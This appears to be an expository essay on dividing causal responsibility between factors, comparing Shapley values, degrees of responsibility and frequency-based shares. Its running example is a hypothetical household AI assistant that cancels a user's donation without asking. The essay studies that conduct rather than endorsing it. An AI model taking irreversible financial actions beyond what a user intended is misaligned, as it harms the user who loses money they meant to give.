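| Each adds half | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Either enough | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 and 1 | −1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

A developer who sees only the last column can't tell whether removing the model's contribution would have saved the donation. Removing it would have saved the donation in the first case, halved the probability of losing the donation in the middle case, and not saved it in the last case.

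### Unequal weights

Shapley himself considered rules that treat otherwise similar players differently. One such rule, the weighted Shapley value, gives each factor a weight and splits each dividend in proportion to the weights. If the instruction has a weight of 3 and the disposition a weight of 1, the instruction gets 0.08 + 0.495 = 0.575 and the disposition gets 0.04 + 0.165 = 0.205.

Kalai and Samet derive these rules by replacing symmetry with an axiom about partnerships, which are groups whose members add nothing unless all of them are present. Under this axiom, a partnership receives its share as if it were one player, and its members then divide that share as they would in a game of their own. Together with standard axioms, this permits only weighted Shapley values, but it doesn't determine the weights. Kalai and Samet suggest basing them on factors such as bargaining ability, patience,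 past experience or the number of people each player represents.

An instruction and a disposition don't bargain, so it is hard to see what would play this role for them. We have no reason to think that a word in the prompt and an example in the training data are comparable units, and weighting by their counts would give the disposition almost all of the 0.66 simply because training sets are large.

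Oddly, fixed weights can also give the smaller share to the factor with the larger weight. Suppose the weights give the instruction three-quarters of the action when both factors are needed. When either factor is enough, the interaction is −1, and the same weights assign three-quarters of it to the instruction. The instruction's share is then 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, and the training's share is 3/4.

Kalai and Samet describe a second family of rules, better suited to sharing costs, that applies the weights directly when either factor is enough. The reversal then appears when both are needed. The two families have essentially only the ordinary Shapley value in common, so a weighted rule that gives the instruction the same share in both cases must use equal halves. This seems a better argument for equal halves than symmetry itself, though we would still need a reason to want the same share in two cases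 that differ so much in what would have saved the donation.

Another option is to take the proportions from the value function. Cho and Joseph discuss the proportional value, which in a two-player game divides the total in proportion to what each player achieves alone. The instruction's separate effect of 0.08 is twice the disposition's 0.04, so the instruction would get 0.52 and the disposition 0.26. This avoids outside weights, but it makes the split depend heavily on rare events. If the disposition alone led to a cancellation with probability 0.04 instead of 0.06, the proportional shares would become about 0.62 and 0.16, while the Shapley values would move only to 0.42 and 0.36. An experimenter would need many runs to distinguish a probability of 0.04 from one of 0.06.

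In the regular version, both separate effects are 0, so the action can't be divided in proportion to them. The extension that Cho and Joseph adopt replaces such zeros with the same tiny number and lets it shrink towards 0. The result is an equal split only because the same number replaces both zeros.

### Putting training first

If we credit the disposition first, which may seem natural because training finished before the user typed anything, it gets only 0.04, since that is all it adds when the user asks for a report. The instruction gets the remaining 0.74. In the reverse order, the instruction gets 0.08 and the disposition gets 0.70.

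Crediting training first therefore doesn't increase its share of responsibility here, because when two factors need each other, the whole interaction goes to the one credited last. A factor gets more by being credited first when the two duplicate each other. If the order and the habit were each enough to cancel the donation, the first one credited would get 1 and the other would get 0.

Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values to handle duplication when explaining the predictions of machine learning models, where two input features often carry the same information. These values keep the other three axioms but drop symmetry, and the analyst chooses how much weight to give each order instead of averaging over all of them equally. If one feature determines the other, an analyst may want to give the earlier feature all the credit. Frye and colleagues describe a "distal" approach,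 which places causes before their effects, and a "proximate" one, which places effects before their causes. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) also treats this as the analyst's preference, since one might want to assign a shared contribution to root causes or to immediate ones.

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race ahead of features such as education and marital status. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. It predicted a good deal about marital status, occupation and other later features, so the ordinary calculation had assigned most of its importance to them. The asymmetric value is probably more useful for detecting discrimination in the network's predictions.

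The distal approach restricts the order only when one factor is a known causal ancestor of another. For example, a person's sex can affect their occupation. The donation example has no such pair, because the model's disposition didn't make the user want to save money. The approach therefore gives the ordinary Shapley value, even though training happened earlier.

The approach would fit some situations better. After months with an assistant that never asks questions, a user might start to write blunter instructions. The assistant's disposition would then be one of the causes of the instruction. What the user wants is also a cause of what the user types, so an analyst who included both as factors could reasonably put the want first.

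Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, average over all orders because they consider any dependence on order arbitrary. Averaging removes the need to choose an order, but 0.08 and 0.74 are answers to different questions, one about a model that checks first and the other about a model that doesn't. The average is therefore no use to a user who wants to know what difference their instruction made to this assistant.

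Dehez notes that when no dividend is negative, the weighted rules, the rules based on orders and the rules that divide each dividend in any way all allow the same set of splits. All three dividends in the noisy example are positive, so without symmetry the instruction's share can be anything from 0.08 to 0.74, and the disposition's share is the rest of the 0.78.

| Rule | Instruction | Disposition | Left undivided |
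|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Weights of 3 and 1 | 0.575 | 0.205 | 0 |
| Proportional value | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Disposition first | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Instruction first | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Separate effects and interaction | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.66 |

### Should anyone divide the interaction?

The rules disagree only about how to divide the interaction. Janzing and colleagues give an example in which three authors write a document together, each adding one section. If we measure contribution by what each person added, each author's contribution is the section they wrote, and the rules have nothing to disagree about. In the donation example, most of the rise in probability comes from the interaction, so it can't be credited to one factor alone in this way.

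The last row of the table contains more information than the others. We can use its values, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.66, to calculate the split under any of the rules, but we can't recover them from the Shapley values, 0.41 and 0.37. Suppose a different assistant cancels with probability 0.02 when neither factor is present, 0.43 with the instruction alone, 0.39 with the disposition alone and 0.80 with both. Its Shapley values are also 0.41 and 0.37, but its interaction is 0. Retraining this assistant to check first would lower the probability of a cancellation only to 0.43, compared with 0.10 in the original example.

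Even the ranking of the two factors is not very informative. Baier and colleagues say that a responsibility value may have no meaning in itself but can still rank events by causal relevance. With two factors, the difference between the Shapley values is always *v*(*I*) − *v*(*D*), which here is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, so the ranking depends entirely on how often the assistant cancels when only one factor is present. That seems a poor basis for ranking them when both were present and the cancellation nearly always needed both.

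A large interaction can also be the most useful finding. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a model that classifies text as positive or negative. In the phrase "not good", the word "not" should interact with "good", and they say a network that shows no such interaction needs fixing. For the household assistant, an interaction of 0.66 suggests that the danger comes mainly from combining a demand for savings with a model that doesn't ask. The developer could make the model check before cancelling anything whenever a user asks it to save money, without changing its behaviour on other tasks.

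Reporting the interaction separately has its own problems. The number of terms grows quickly, since ten factors have 1,023 possible groups. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. We get 0.66 by assuming that the separate effects would add up without any interaction, giving a probability of 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.14. But the instruction alone multiplies the background probability by 5 and the disposition alone multiplies it by 3, so in terms of relative risk, the expected probability without any interaction is 0.30. The actual 0.80 is far above both, so the two factors reinforce each other on either scale, but 0.66 is only one possible measure of how strongly.

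The more serious objection is that this leaves most of the action undivided for someone who asked for a division. The three numbers are still better than two for a developer who wants to prevent the next cancellation. They are less helpful to a user and a developer who have agreed to share the cost of replacing a $100 donation in proportion to their causal shares. Under the Shapley value, the user would pay about $53 and the developer $47, but if they credited the disposition first, the user would pay about $95. They would have to agree on a rule first, and they would need a reason beyond the four probabilities for choosing it.

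## Where do degrees of responsibility and Shapley values agree, and where must they differ?

The two measures must differ whenever an action had more than one but-for cause. No rule can give 1 to every but-for cause, avoid negative amounts, and make all the parts add up to 1. In the regular version of the donation example, the instruction and the disposition are both but-for causes, so each would get 1. Since no other part could be negative, the total would be at least 2.

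When an action depends on both the user's preferences and the model's training, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1 for each factor, since the degrees need not add up to a fixed total. Shapley values must add up to the total effect, which is 1 here, so each factor gets 1/2. One could also give each factor 1 and subtract 1 for the overlap, but it is hard to say which factor the −1 belongs to.

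A factor's degree of responsibility is 1 if removing it would have prevented the cancellation. Shapley values instead divide a fixed total among the factors, so one factor's share can rise only if another's falls.

If each of *n* factors would have been enough alone, every factor's degree of responsibility and Shapley value are both 1/*n*. If all *n* were necessary, each factor's Shapley value is still 1/*n*, but its degree of responsibility is 1.

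### One instruction and two reasons not to ask

Most real cases mix the two patterns. Suppose an operator, a company that offers the assistant to households, has written a system prompt (standing text that the model receives before the conversation starts) with a line telling the model to act without confirming. The model also has the trained disposition to act without asking, and either the line or the disposition is enough to make it skip the check. If we set *P* to 1 when the prompt contains that line and 0 otherwise, then *C* = *I* × max(*P*, *D*). In this case, all three factors are present.

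Without the instruction, the assistant would have kept the donation, so the instruction's degree of responsibility is 1. Removing the prompt alone changes nothing, because the disposition remains. The outcome depends on the prompt only after we make one other change, removing the disposition, so the prompt's degree is 1/2. The disposition's degree is 1/2 for the same reason.

For the Shapley values, we go through the six orders and note which factor completes the cancellation.

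| Order | Factor that completes the cancellation |
|---|---|
| instruction, prompt, disposition | prompt |
| instruction, disposition, prompt | disposition |
| prompt, instruction, disposition | instruction |
| prompt, disposition, instruction | instruction |
| disposition, instruction, prompt | instruction |
| disposition, prompt, instruction | instruction |

The instruction completes it in four of the six orders, and the prompt and the disposition each complete it in one, so their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 respectively.

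Both measures rank the instruction first and the other two factors equal, but the instruction's degree of responsibility is twice the prompt's, while its Shapley value is four times the prompt's. Rescaling the degrees to add up to 1 gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which leaves the ratio at two to one. The gap grows as more interchangeable reasons not to ask are added. With *m* such reasons, the instruction's degree is *m* times that of each reason, and its Shapley value is *m*² times as large.

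A factor's degree of responsibility and its Shapley value can't be worked out from each other. The prompt's Shapley value here is 1/6, which is also what each of six factors would get if all six had been necessary. Removing any one of those six would have saved the donation, but removing the prompt here would not have. Similarly, a degree of responsibility of 1/2 goes with a Shapley value of 1/6 here, but with a Shapley value of 1/2 when the user's order and the model's habit were each enough to cancel the donation.

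### Where the but-for test enters the Shapley value

Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020) work out an exact connection between the two approaches in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*. They study classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes, such as a bank's program for granting or refusing loans. In the loan example, the factors are the applicant's features, such as age or number of recent credit inquiries.

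Their simplest score, COUNTER, is an averaged but-for test. For an applicant whom the bank refused, it holds all features but one fixed, redraws that one from the population, and measures the average drop in refusals. For example, the bank refuses Alice, but once gave a loan to someone born in Luxembourg who was otherwise exactly like her. Changing her birthplace to Luxembourg would change the result. But the bank also refused nearly everyone else who differed from Alice only in birthplace, so averaging gives birthplace a very low score.

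A second score, RESP, adapts the degree of responsibility. RESP equals a feature's COUNTER score when that score isn't zero. When it is zero, RESP is calculated by changing as few other features as possible until this one makes a difference, then dividing the resulting score by one plus the number of changes. For example, if fewer credit inquiries wouldn't help Alice at 30 but would at 35, one change is needed, to her age, so the score for inquiries is divided by 2.

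Bertossi and colleagues compare these scores with SHAP, a widely used score that applies the Shapley value to features. They group the terms of a feature's SHAP score into levels according to how many other features are already in place when that feature is added. They prove that the last level, where all the others are in place, equals the feature's COUNTER score divided by *n*, the number of features.

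The donation example has the same structure. In the noisy version, the instruction's Shapley value is 0.41. The last level contributes 0.37 of that, which is half the instruction's but-for effect of 0.74. In the regular version, the last level contributes the whole value, so the Shapley value is the but-for effect divided by 2, a division that the degree of responsibility leaves out.

In the three-factor case, the prompt adds nothing when it comes last, because the disposition is already there. Its Shapley value of 1/6 comes entirely from the order in which it arrives after the instruction but before the disposition. Its degree of responsibility is based on the same hypothetical situation, where the instruction is present and the disposition is absent, but equals 1/2.

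Bertossi and colleagues think this result mostly shows how different the scores are, since SHAP has many other levels and RESP equals COUNTER only when no other feature needs to change. SHAP scores can also be negative, as some were in their experiments. On a credit-risk dataset, they found RESP very close to an explanation based on the model's inner workings. This is some evidence that RESP is useful, but they say the field has no agreed benchmark for explanations.

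### When do the rankings match?

Degrees of responsibility and Shapley values both rank but-for causes equally with one another and above all other factors in a regular case, meaning one where the action either happens or doesn't, all the factors are present, and adding a factor never prevents the action. Adding another factor to a group that lacks a but-for cause never produces the action. Adding the but-for cause to the same group sometimes does, for instance when the group contains every factor except these two, so the but-for cause has a larger Shapley value. It also has a degree of responsibility of 1, while the other factor has at most 1/2. The two rankings can therefore conflict only over factors that were not but-for causes.

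Database researchers have studied such factors by asking how much each row of a database contributed to a "yes" answer to a yes-or-no question. *The Causal-Effect Score in Data Management* (Azúa and Bertossi, 2025) gives the example of a table of links between places, where the question is whether there is a route from *a* to *b*. The three routes have one, two and three links. Every link has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, because making it decisive requires breaking the other two routes, with one deletion each. The direct link is therefore no more responsible than a link that needs two others to complete its route.

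Results like this are why researchers first applied a different measure, the causal-effect score, to databases. A row's score is how much adding it raises the probability of a "yes" when every other row is present independently with probability 1/2. The Shapley value is calculated the same way, except that it averages over all probabilities from 0 to 1 instead of using only 1/2. In the three-factor case, the causal-effect scores are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which don't add up to 1 either.

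| Link | Degree of responsibility | Causal-effect score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the one-link route | 1/3 | 0.656 | 0.583 |
| On the two-link route | 1/3 | 0.219 | 0.133 |
| On the three-link route | 1/3 | 0.094 | 0.050 |

In *Causality-Based Scores Alignment in Explainable Data Management* (2025), the same two researchers study when such scores rank rows alike. They call two scores aligned if at least one of them never reverses the other's order. A score that gives every row the same number is aligned with any other score, so all three columns of the table count as aligned.

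For questions that use each table of the database only once, they prove that responsibility and causal effect are always aligned if the question has one of two simple forms. In the first, a single item must appear in every table, as in "Is there a customer who is on all three lists?" In the second, the conditions have nothing in common, as in "Is there a customer on this list and a product on that one?" The three-factor case has the second form, with the instruction on one list and the two reasons not to ask on the other. The Shapley value also gives a compatible order in both forms, because the causal-effect ranking is the same at any probability, not just 1/2.

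Azúa and Bertossi also claim that for every other question of this kind, responsibility and causal effect conflict in some database, provided that some rows count as fixed background. This claim looks unreliable, because the two small examples behind the proof don't seem to work. In one, a row is supposed to have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and another row 1/3, but by their definition both degrees are 1/3. A larger example, with fourteen rows and no fixed background, does produce a conflict.

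They also give a sound counterexample for the Shapley value. We can read it as the question "Is there a customer who has placed an order and made a complaint?" Each order and each complaint is a row. The first customer has one order and two complaints, and the second has two orders and four complaints.

To make one of the first customer's complaints decisive, we have to delete three rows, which are that customer's other complaint and the second customer's two orders. To make one of the second customer's complaints decisive, we have to delete four, which are that customer's three other complaints and the first customer's order. So the degrees of responsibility are 1/4 and 1/5. The causal-effect scores, about 0.074 and 0.059, rank the complaints in the same order, but the Shapley values are about 0.060 and 0.067, which ranks the second customer's complaint higher.

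The Shapley value gives more weight than the causal-effect score to situations where few rows are present. In those situations, one of the second customer's complaints is about twice as likely to have a matching order, because it could match either of two orders. This doesn't affect the degree of responsibility, which depends only on the shortest list of deletions from the full set of rows.

The same pattern could arise with an assistant that has access to two bank accounts. It might cancel a donation from the first account if it has one particular instruction and either of two dispositions, and from the second if it has either of two instructions and any of four dispositions. A developer asking which disposition contributed more would then get opposite answers from the two measures. Azúa and Bertossi leave open which score to use, and say that people would first have to agree on what makes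 a good explanation.

### Choosing a measure for people and machines

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, reject both measures. They object that methods based on actual causation and Shapley values put too much blame on whoever contributes more to a task. The paper they cite for this is about explaining machine learning models, and they don't work through a case, but one is easy to construct.

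Suppose an assistant handles 900 of a household's 1,000 payments and gets 9 wrong, while a family member handles the other 100 and gets 2 wrong. If we divide the 11 mistakes by Shapley value, the assistant gets 9 and the family member gets 2. The assistant therefore gets 82% of the blame, although its error rate is 1% and the family member's is 2%. Degrees of responsibility don't account for the number of payments each handled either, because whoever made a mistake has a degree of 1 for it.

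The problem comes from what we chose to divide. If we count only mistakes beyond the 1% we might expect from a careful worker, the Shapley value gives the assistant 0 and the person 1. The objection is therefore a good reason to choose the value function carefully, but it doesn't show that the Shapley value is at fault.

Qi and colleagues also use this kind of comparison. In their framework, an action is blameworthy to the extent that it makes a bad outcome more likely than a reference action would have, and less blameworthy if it also saved money or effort. For individual errors, they use categories instead of numbers. They tested the framework on chest X-rays, with a weaker image model as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. The AI decided the cases it was confident about and flagged the rest for the doctor.

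Of 158 errors, the doctor alone would have avoided 73, and Qi and colleagues hold the AI and the designers of the flagging mechanism responsible for those. The doctor would have made the other 85 anyway. The AI had flagged 2 of these, which count against the doctor. Qi and colleagues hold the AI and the designers responsible for the 83 it had not flagged, even though flagging them would have made no difference, arguing that an AI should always consider asking for help. That may be a sensible standard of conduct, but it doesn't measure causal contribution. They also don't divide responsibility between the AI and the designers.

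Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, choose the Shapley value and cite as an advantage that it makes responsibility reflect contribution. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow and crash unless at least one stops. When braking, the first car fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, so they crash.

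To calculate a value for each group of cars, Mu and Najib keep the choices of the cars in the group and suppose that all the others do whatever makes a crash least likely. If only the first car's choice is kept, the second brakes, and the probability of a crash is 0.6. If only the second car's choice is kept, it is 0.2. If both brake, it is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The Shapley values are

first car: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

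second car: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

These add up to 0.88, because the cars could not have avoided the other 0.12 by braking.

Both cars did the same thing, but the first gets more than twice as much responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work. This is a partial answer to Qi and colleagues, since "contribution" here means how much a car could have lowered the risk, not how much of the task it did. Some people will also find the result odd because it favours the owner of the car with worse brakes. If that owner had neglected the car, we would need to add maintenance as a separate choice.

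Mu and Najib don't claim to have a definitive account of responsibility. They set aside Chockler and Halpern's approach partly because they think it is better suited to reasoning about beliefs and intentions than to strategies that play out over time. This reason concerns modelling, so it doesn't determine which measure would be right for a case that both approaches can handle, like the donation.

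*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* keeps degrees of responsibility for multi-agent systems but changes how they work. Its methods prevent an agent from lowering its own degree by arranging things so that more of its actions would have to change to alter the outcome.

Shapley values have a similar weakness. Suppose that in the three-factor case the developer wrote the system prompt as well as training the model. With the disposition alone, the developer's share would have been 1/2. With the prompt added, the developer's two factors get 1/6 each, or 1/3 in total, so the developer has reduced its share by giving the model a second reason not to ask. The user's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the user typed the same message and the donation would have been made without the prompt.

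We can prevent this by treating each party as one player, however many factors it supplied, which returns the developer's share to 1/2. But if a separate operator supplied the prompt, there are three parties, and the user's share is 2/3 again.

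## What share follows when only the frequencies are known?

In the noisy version of the example, the assistant cancels the donation in 80% of runs with both factors present. One cancelled donation doesn't reveal what would have happened in the same run with a different request or a different model. Suppose we know only how often the assistant cancels under each combination of factors. If we split a cancellation equally whenever both factors mattered, 51.25% of it goes to the instruction, 46.25% to the disposition and 2.5% to the background.

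*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate shares of responsibility from frequencies. Its main case is a person who smoked, worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. Nobody can observe what would have happened to this person without the cigarettes or without the asbestos, but researchers know roughly how common lung cancer is among people with both exposures, only one, or neither.

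### Causal types

A causal type lists what would have happened in one case under each combination of the two factors. Each of the four combinations either produces the outcome or doesn't, so there are 16 types. Eight of them fit a cancellation that happened with both factors present.

Luo and colleagues narrow these down to five types by assuming monotonicity, which means that neither factor ever prevents the outcome. The table lists the five types for the donation example, along with the equal-split rule and how many of 1,000 runs with both factors present belong to each type.

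| Causal type | Outcome with neither, instruction only, disposition only, both | Instruction's share | Disposition's share | Runs in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 50% | 660 to 700 |
| Instruction decides | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 100% | 0% | 40 to 80 |
| Disposition decides | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0% | 100% | 0 to 40 |
| Either enough | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 to 40 |
| Cancels regardless | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 0% | 20 |

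In the other 200 runs, the assistant would not have cancelled under any combination.

The ranges come from counting runs. The assistant cancels in 2% of runs with neither factor, so it would cancel regardless in 20 of the 1,000. Let *x* be the number of other runs in which either factor alone would be enough. The disposition alone would lead to a cancellation in 60 runs, which include the 20 and the *x*, so the cancellation depends only on the disposition in 40 − *x*. The instruction alone would lead to one in 100 runs, so the cancellation depends only on the instruction in 80 − *x*. Of the 800 cancellations, that leaves 660 + *x* that needed both factors. No count can be negative, so *x* is between 0 and 40, and cancellations that needed both factors make up between 82.5% and 87.5% of the total.

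We don't need to know *x* to apply the equal-split rule. The instruction gets half of the 660 + *x* runs, all of the 80 − *x* and half of the *x*, so *x* cancels and the total is 410 runs. The disposition gets 370 and the background gets 20. Out of 800 runs, these shares are 51.25%, 46.25% and 2.5%.

These shares are the Shapley values, 0.41 and 0.37, divided by 0.80. We can see why from the general formula, written with the same value function *v* as before:

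share of *I* = [*v*(*I*, *D*) + *v*(*I*) − *v*(*D*) − *v*(neither)] / 2*v*(*I*, *D*)

Half of the expression in brackets is the instruction's Shapley value. Within each type, the equal split is the Shapley value of a case with no randomness. Because Shapley values are additive, averaging them over all 1,000 runs gives the Shapley value for the noisy version. The 200 runs with no cancellation add nothing to the total, so the average over only the 800 cancellations is that Shapley value divided by 0.80.

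A developer who has already calculated the Shapley values therefore gets no new numbers from the equal-split rule. The framework does make the numbers easier to interpret, as an average over the ways this cancellation could have happened. It also lets people who dislike the equal split choose a different rule for each type.

### Assumptions behind the formula

Besides monotonicity, Luo and colleagues assume no confounding, which means that the factors present in a case are independent of its causal type. As with the Shapley value, a developer can ensure this by setting the factors instead of observing them, for instance by running all four combinations on the same simulated households. The framework also requires that neither factor affects the other.

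Monotonicity is harder to check. Luo and colleagues support it by noting that the cancer risk never falls when they add an exposure, but this only shows that the exposures are harmful on average. In the donation example, changing the request from a report to a hard cut raises the frequency of cancellation from 6% to 80%. Yet the four frequencies can't rule out that, in a few households, the blunter request leads the assistant to present a plan first and so saves a donation it would have cancelled while compiling a report.

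### Smoking and asbestos

The figures for the lung cancer case come from a survey of men in Telemark, Norway. Lung cancer occurred in 0.12% of men with neither exposure, 0.95% of those who only smoked, 0.67% of those exposed only to asbestos and 4.51% of those with both exposures. For a man with lung cancer and both exposures, the equal-split formula assigns 51.77% to smoking, 45.57% to asbestos and 2.66% to background causes such as genetic susceptibility. Between 66.74% and 78.94% of the cancers in men with both exposures needed both to occur. For a man with lung cancer who only smoked, smoking's share is 87.37%.

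The survey is too small to justify two decimal places. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) give the underlying counts in *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures*, and the 0.67% comes from 5 cancers among 749 men. With 10 cancers instead of 5, smoking's share would have been about 44% and asbestos's about 53%, reversing their ranking.

Their paper, which appeared a few months before the one on apportioning responsibility, tries to estimate a single probability for each type, instead of a range, by adding a second outcome, body weight. If body weight follows a different bell curve in each causal type, the frequency of each type can be calculated from the overall mixture of weights. Among men who had both exposures, the method gives 71.01% of cancers as needing both, with smoking the deciding factor in 14.16% and asbestos in 7.84%. But the body weights were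 artificial, so these figures illustrate the method and are not findings about real patients.

An equal split of these types gives smoking a 51.84% share, although the paper's worked example mistakenly lists that number under asbestos. An older method, which chooses the most evenly spread set of types that fits the data, puts the both-needed type at 68.97% and also gives smoking 51.84%. The small difference from 51.77% is mostly due to rounding. Knowing the types more exactly makes no real difference to the equal-split share, for the same reason that *x* dropped out of the calculation for the assistant.

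### Other rules for the same frequencies

Luo and colleagues also try three rules that don't split each case equally. Their "balanced" rule leaves a large part of each case to the background. For example, when both exposures were needed, each gets 30% and the background 40%. A workplace-oriented rule is for cases where an employer's negligence seems more blameworthy than smoking. It gives asbestos 60% when both exposures were needed, and 20% even when smoking alone decided the outcome. A smoking-oriented rule swaps the shares of asbestos and smoking.

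The table applies all four rules to the Norwegian figures and to the assistant. For the assistant, the instruction replaces smoking and the disposition replaces asbestos.

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Instruction | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 51.77% | 45.57% | 51.25% | 46.25% |
| Balanced | 32.55% | 30.07% | 31.5% | 29.5% |
| Smoking-oriented | 61.15–62.37% | 35.23–36.45% | 60.75–61.25% | 36.5–37% |
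| Workplace-oriented | 40.20–41.42% | 56.19–57.41% | 40.5–41% | 56.75–57.25% |

The last two rules give ranges because they fail what Luo and colleagues call the balance condition. This can be seen by comparing two pairs of runs. In the first pair, the instruction alone determines the outcome of one run and the disposition alone determines the outcome of the other. In the second pair, one run needs both factors for a cancellation and the other needs only one, whichever it is. Both pairs give zero cancellations when neither factor is present, one with only the instruction, one with only the disposition, and two with both. Replacing one pair with the other therefore leaves all four frequencies unchanged, so no amount of frequency data can show which pair occurred. A rule gives a single figure only if each factor's total share is the same for both pairs.

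The equal-split rule passes because it gives smoking the same total from both pairs: 100% + 0% from the first and 50% + 50% from the second. The workplace-oriented rule gives smoking 80% + 0% from the first pair but 40% + 30%, or 70%, from the second. In the donation example, each replacement therefore lowers the instruction's total by a tenth of a run. There can be up to 40 replacements, so the instruction's share can vary by 4 runs out of 800, or half a percentage point.

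Changing the rule moves the instruction's share from 31.5% to about 61%, which is far more than this uncertainty does. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to experts in the relevant field. Their own reasons for departing from the equal split mostly concern blame or legal practice. If smoking alone decided whether a worker got cancer, the asbestos contributed nothing causally, and giving it a 20% share is a judgement about the employer. People already use quite arbitrary rules in other fields, such as the common rule in online advertising that gives all the credit for a sale to the last ad the customer clicked. Applied here, that rule would attribute the whole cancellation to the user's message.

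The choice of rule matters less when one factor alone causes most of the effect. Luo and colleagues repeat the calculation with a hypothetical risk of 4% for asbestos alone, and even the smoking-oriented rule then gives smoking a share of only about a third. The choice matters much more in the donation example, because few cancellations happen without both factors.

### The probability of necessity

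The probability of necessity is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without a factor, given that both occurred. It applies the but-for test to cases where we can't be sure of the answer. The instruction was necessary in the runs where both factors were needed and in those where the instruction alone decided the outcome, which together make up 740 of the 800 cancellations, or 92.5%. The disposition was necessary in 700, or 87.5%.

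The two probabilities add up to 180% because every run in which both factors were needed counts toward both. In the lung cancer case, the same calculation gives about 85% for smoking and 79% for asbestos. Luo and colleagues point out that such figures can total well over 100%, so they don't determine how to divide responsibility. But 92.5% is more useful than 51.25% to a user who wants to know whether different wording would have saved the donation.

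We can also average Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility over the types. A run counts as 1 if the factor was necessary and as 1/2 if either factor alone was enough. Here *x* doesn't drop out, so the frequencies give only a range, between 92.5% and 95% for the instruction and between 87.5% and 90% for the disposition.

Courts have used a rule of thumb that attributes a disease to an exposure if the exposure more than doubles the risk. Under monotonicity, this is the same as requiring a probability of necessity above 50%. Luo and colleagues describe a British case, *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, in which asbestos at work had multiplied the risk by only about 1.18. That corresponds to a probability of necessity of about 15%, but the UK Supreme Court still assigned full responsibility to the workplace exposure because it had materially increased the risk. The rule wouldn't help to choose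 between the user and the developer, because the instruction and the disposition both far more than double the probability of a cancellation. The instruction multiplies it by about 13 and the disposition by 8.

### Does a single run have a causal type?

A worker's causal type presumably depends on facts about the worker's body. The assistant's type could similarly depend on facts about the household if the 80% came entirely from differences between households, with the assistant always cancelling in some and never in others. But suppose we send the same prompt to the same model 1,000 times and it cancels in 800 runs. The runs differ only in their random draws, and it isn't obvious that there is any fact about what a given run would have produced with another prompt.

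The model's probabilities alone don't determine the share. Suppose the assistant makes a single choice between cancelling and asking. The software's sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the assistant cancels if the number is below the model's probability of cancelling. That probability is 0.80 with the actual instruction and 0.06 with a request for a report. If the assistant cancelled, the number was below 0.80. With the same number, a request for a report would have led to a cancellation only if the number was below 0.06. The instruction was therefore necessary for the cancellation with probability 0.74/0.80, or 92.5%.

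Now suppose a different sampler draws a separate number for every possible prompt. The actual cancellation then carries no information about the number drawn for the report, so the assistant would have cancelled anyway with probability 0.06, and the instruction was necessary with probability 0.94. Both samplers produce the same frequencies. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that two causal models can give the same results for every intervention but different answers about what would have happened in a particular case.

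Separate draws also break monotonicity. In 0.06 × 0.20 = 1.2% of runs, the assistant would cancel if the user asked for a report but not if the user asked for a hard cut. This barely changes the shares. If we use the Shapley value within each type, including types where a factor prevents a cancellation, separate draws give about 51% to the instruction, 47% to the disposition and 2% to the background.

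The probability of necessity can change more. The other assistant from the discussion of Shapley values cancels with probability 0.43 given the instruction alone, 0.39 given the disposition alone and 0.80 given both. The probability that the instruction was necessary is 51% if the sampler reuses the random number and 61% if it draws a new one. For the original assistant, the probability is at least 92.5% under any sampler, because at most 60 of the 800 cancellations could also have happened with a request for a report.

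### Replaying the same random draws

Someone who controls the software can choose a sampler and then replay a run with its random draws held fixed. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) do this with the Gumbel-max trick in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The sampler takes the logarithm of each probability, adds a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution and picks the token with the highest total. Over many draws, the frequency of each token matches its probability. To replay the run, we change the prompt, let the model recalculate the probabilities and add the same random numbers.

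Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each position in the output. Reusing an ordinary random seed isn't enough, because the random numbers no longer line up when the two inputs have different lengths.

Ravfogel and colleagues use the same trick to replay a text after changing the model, for example by editing a fact it has learned or training it to follow instructions. We would need this kind of replay for the disposition. Their method also works when nobody saved the random numbers, because it samples numbers that could have produced the observed text. In their experiments, even narrow changes had side effects, such as altering unrelated completions. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* had already used fixed Gumbel noise to attribute responsibility among several agents.

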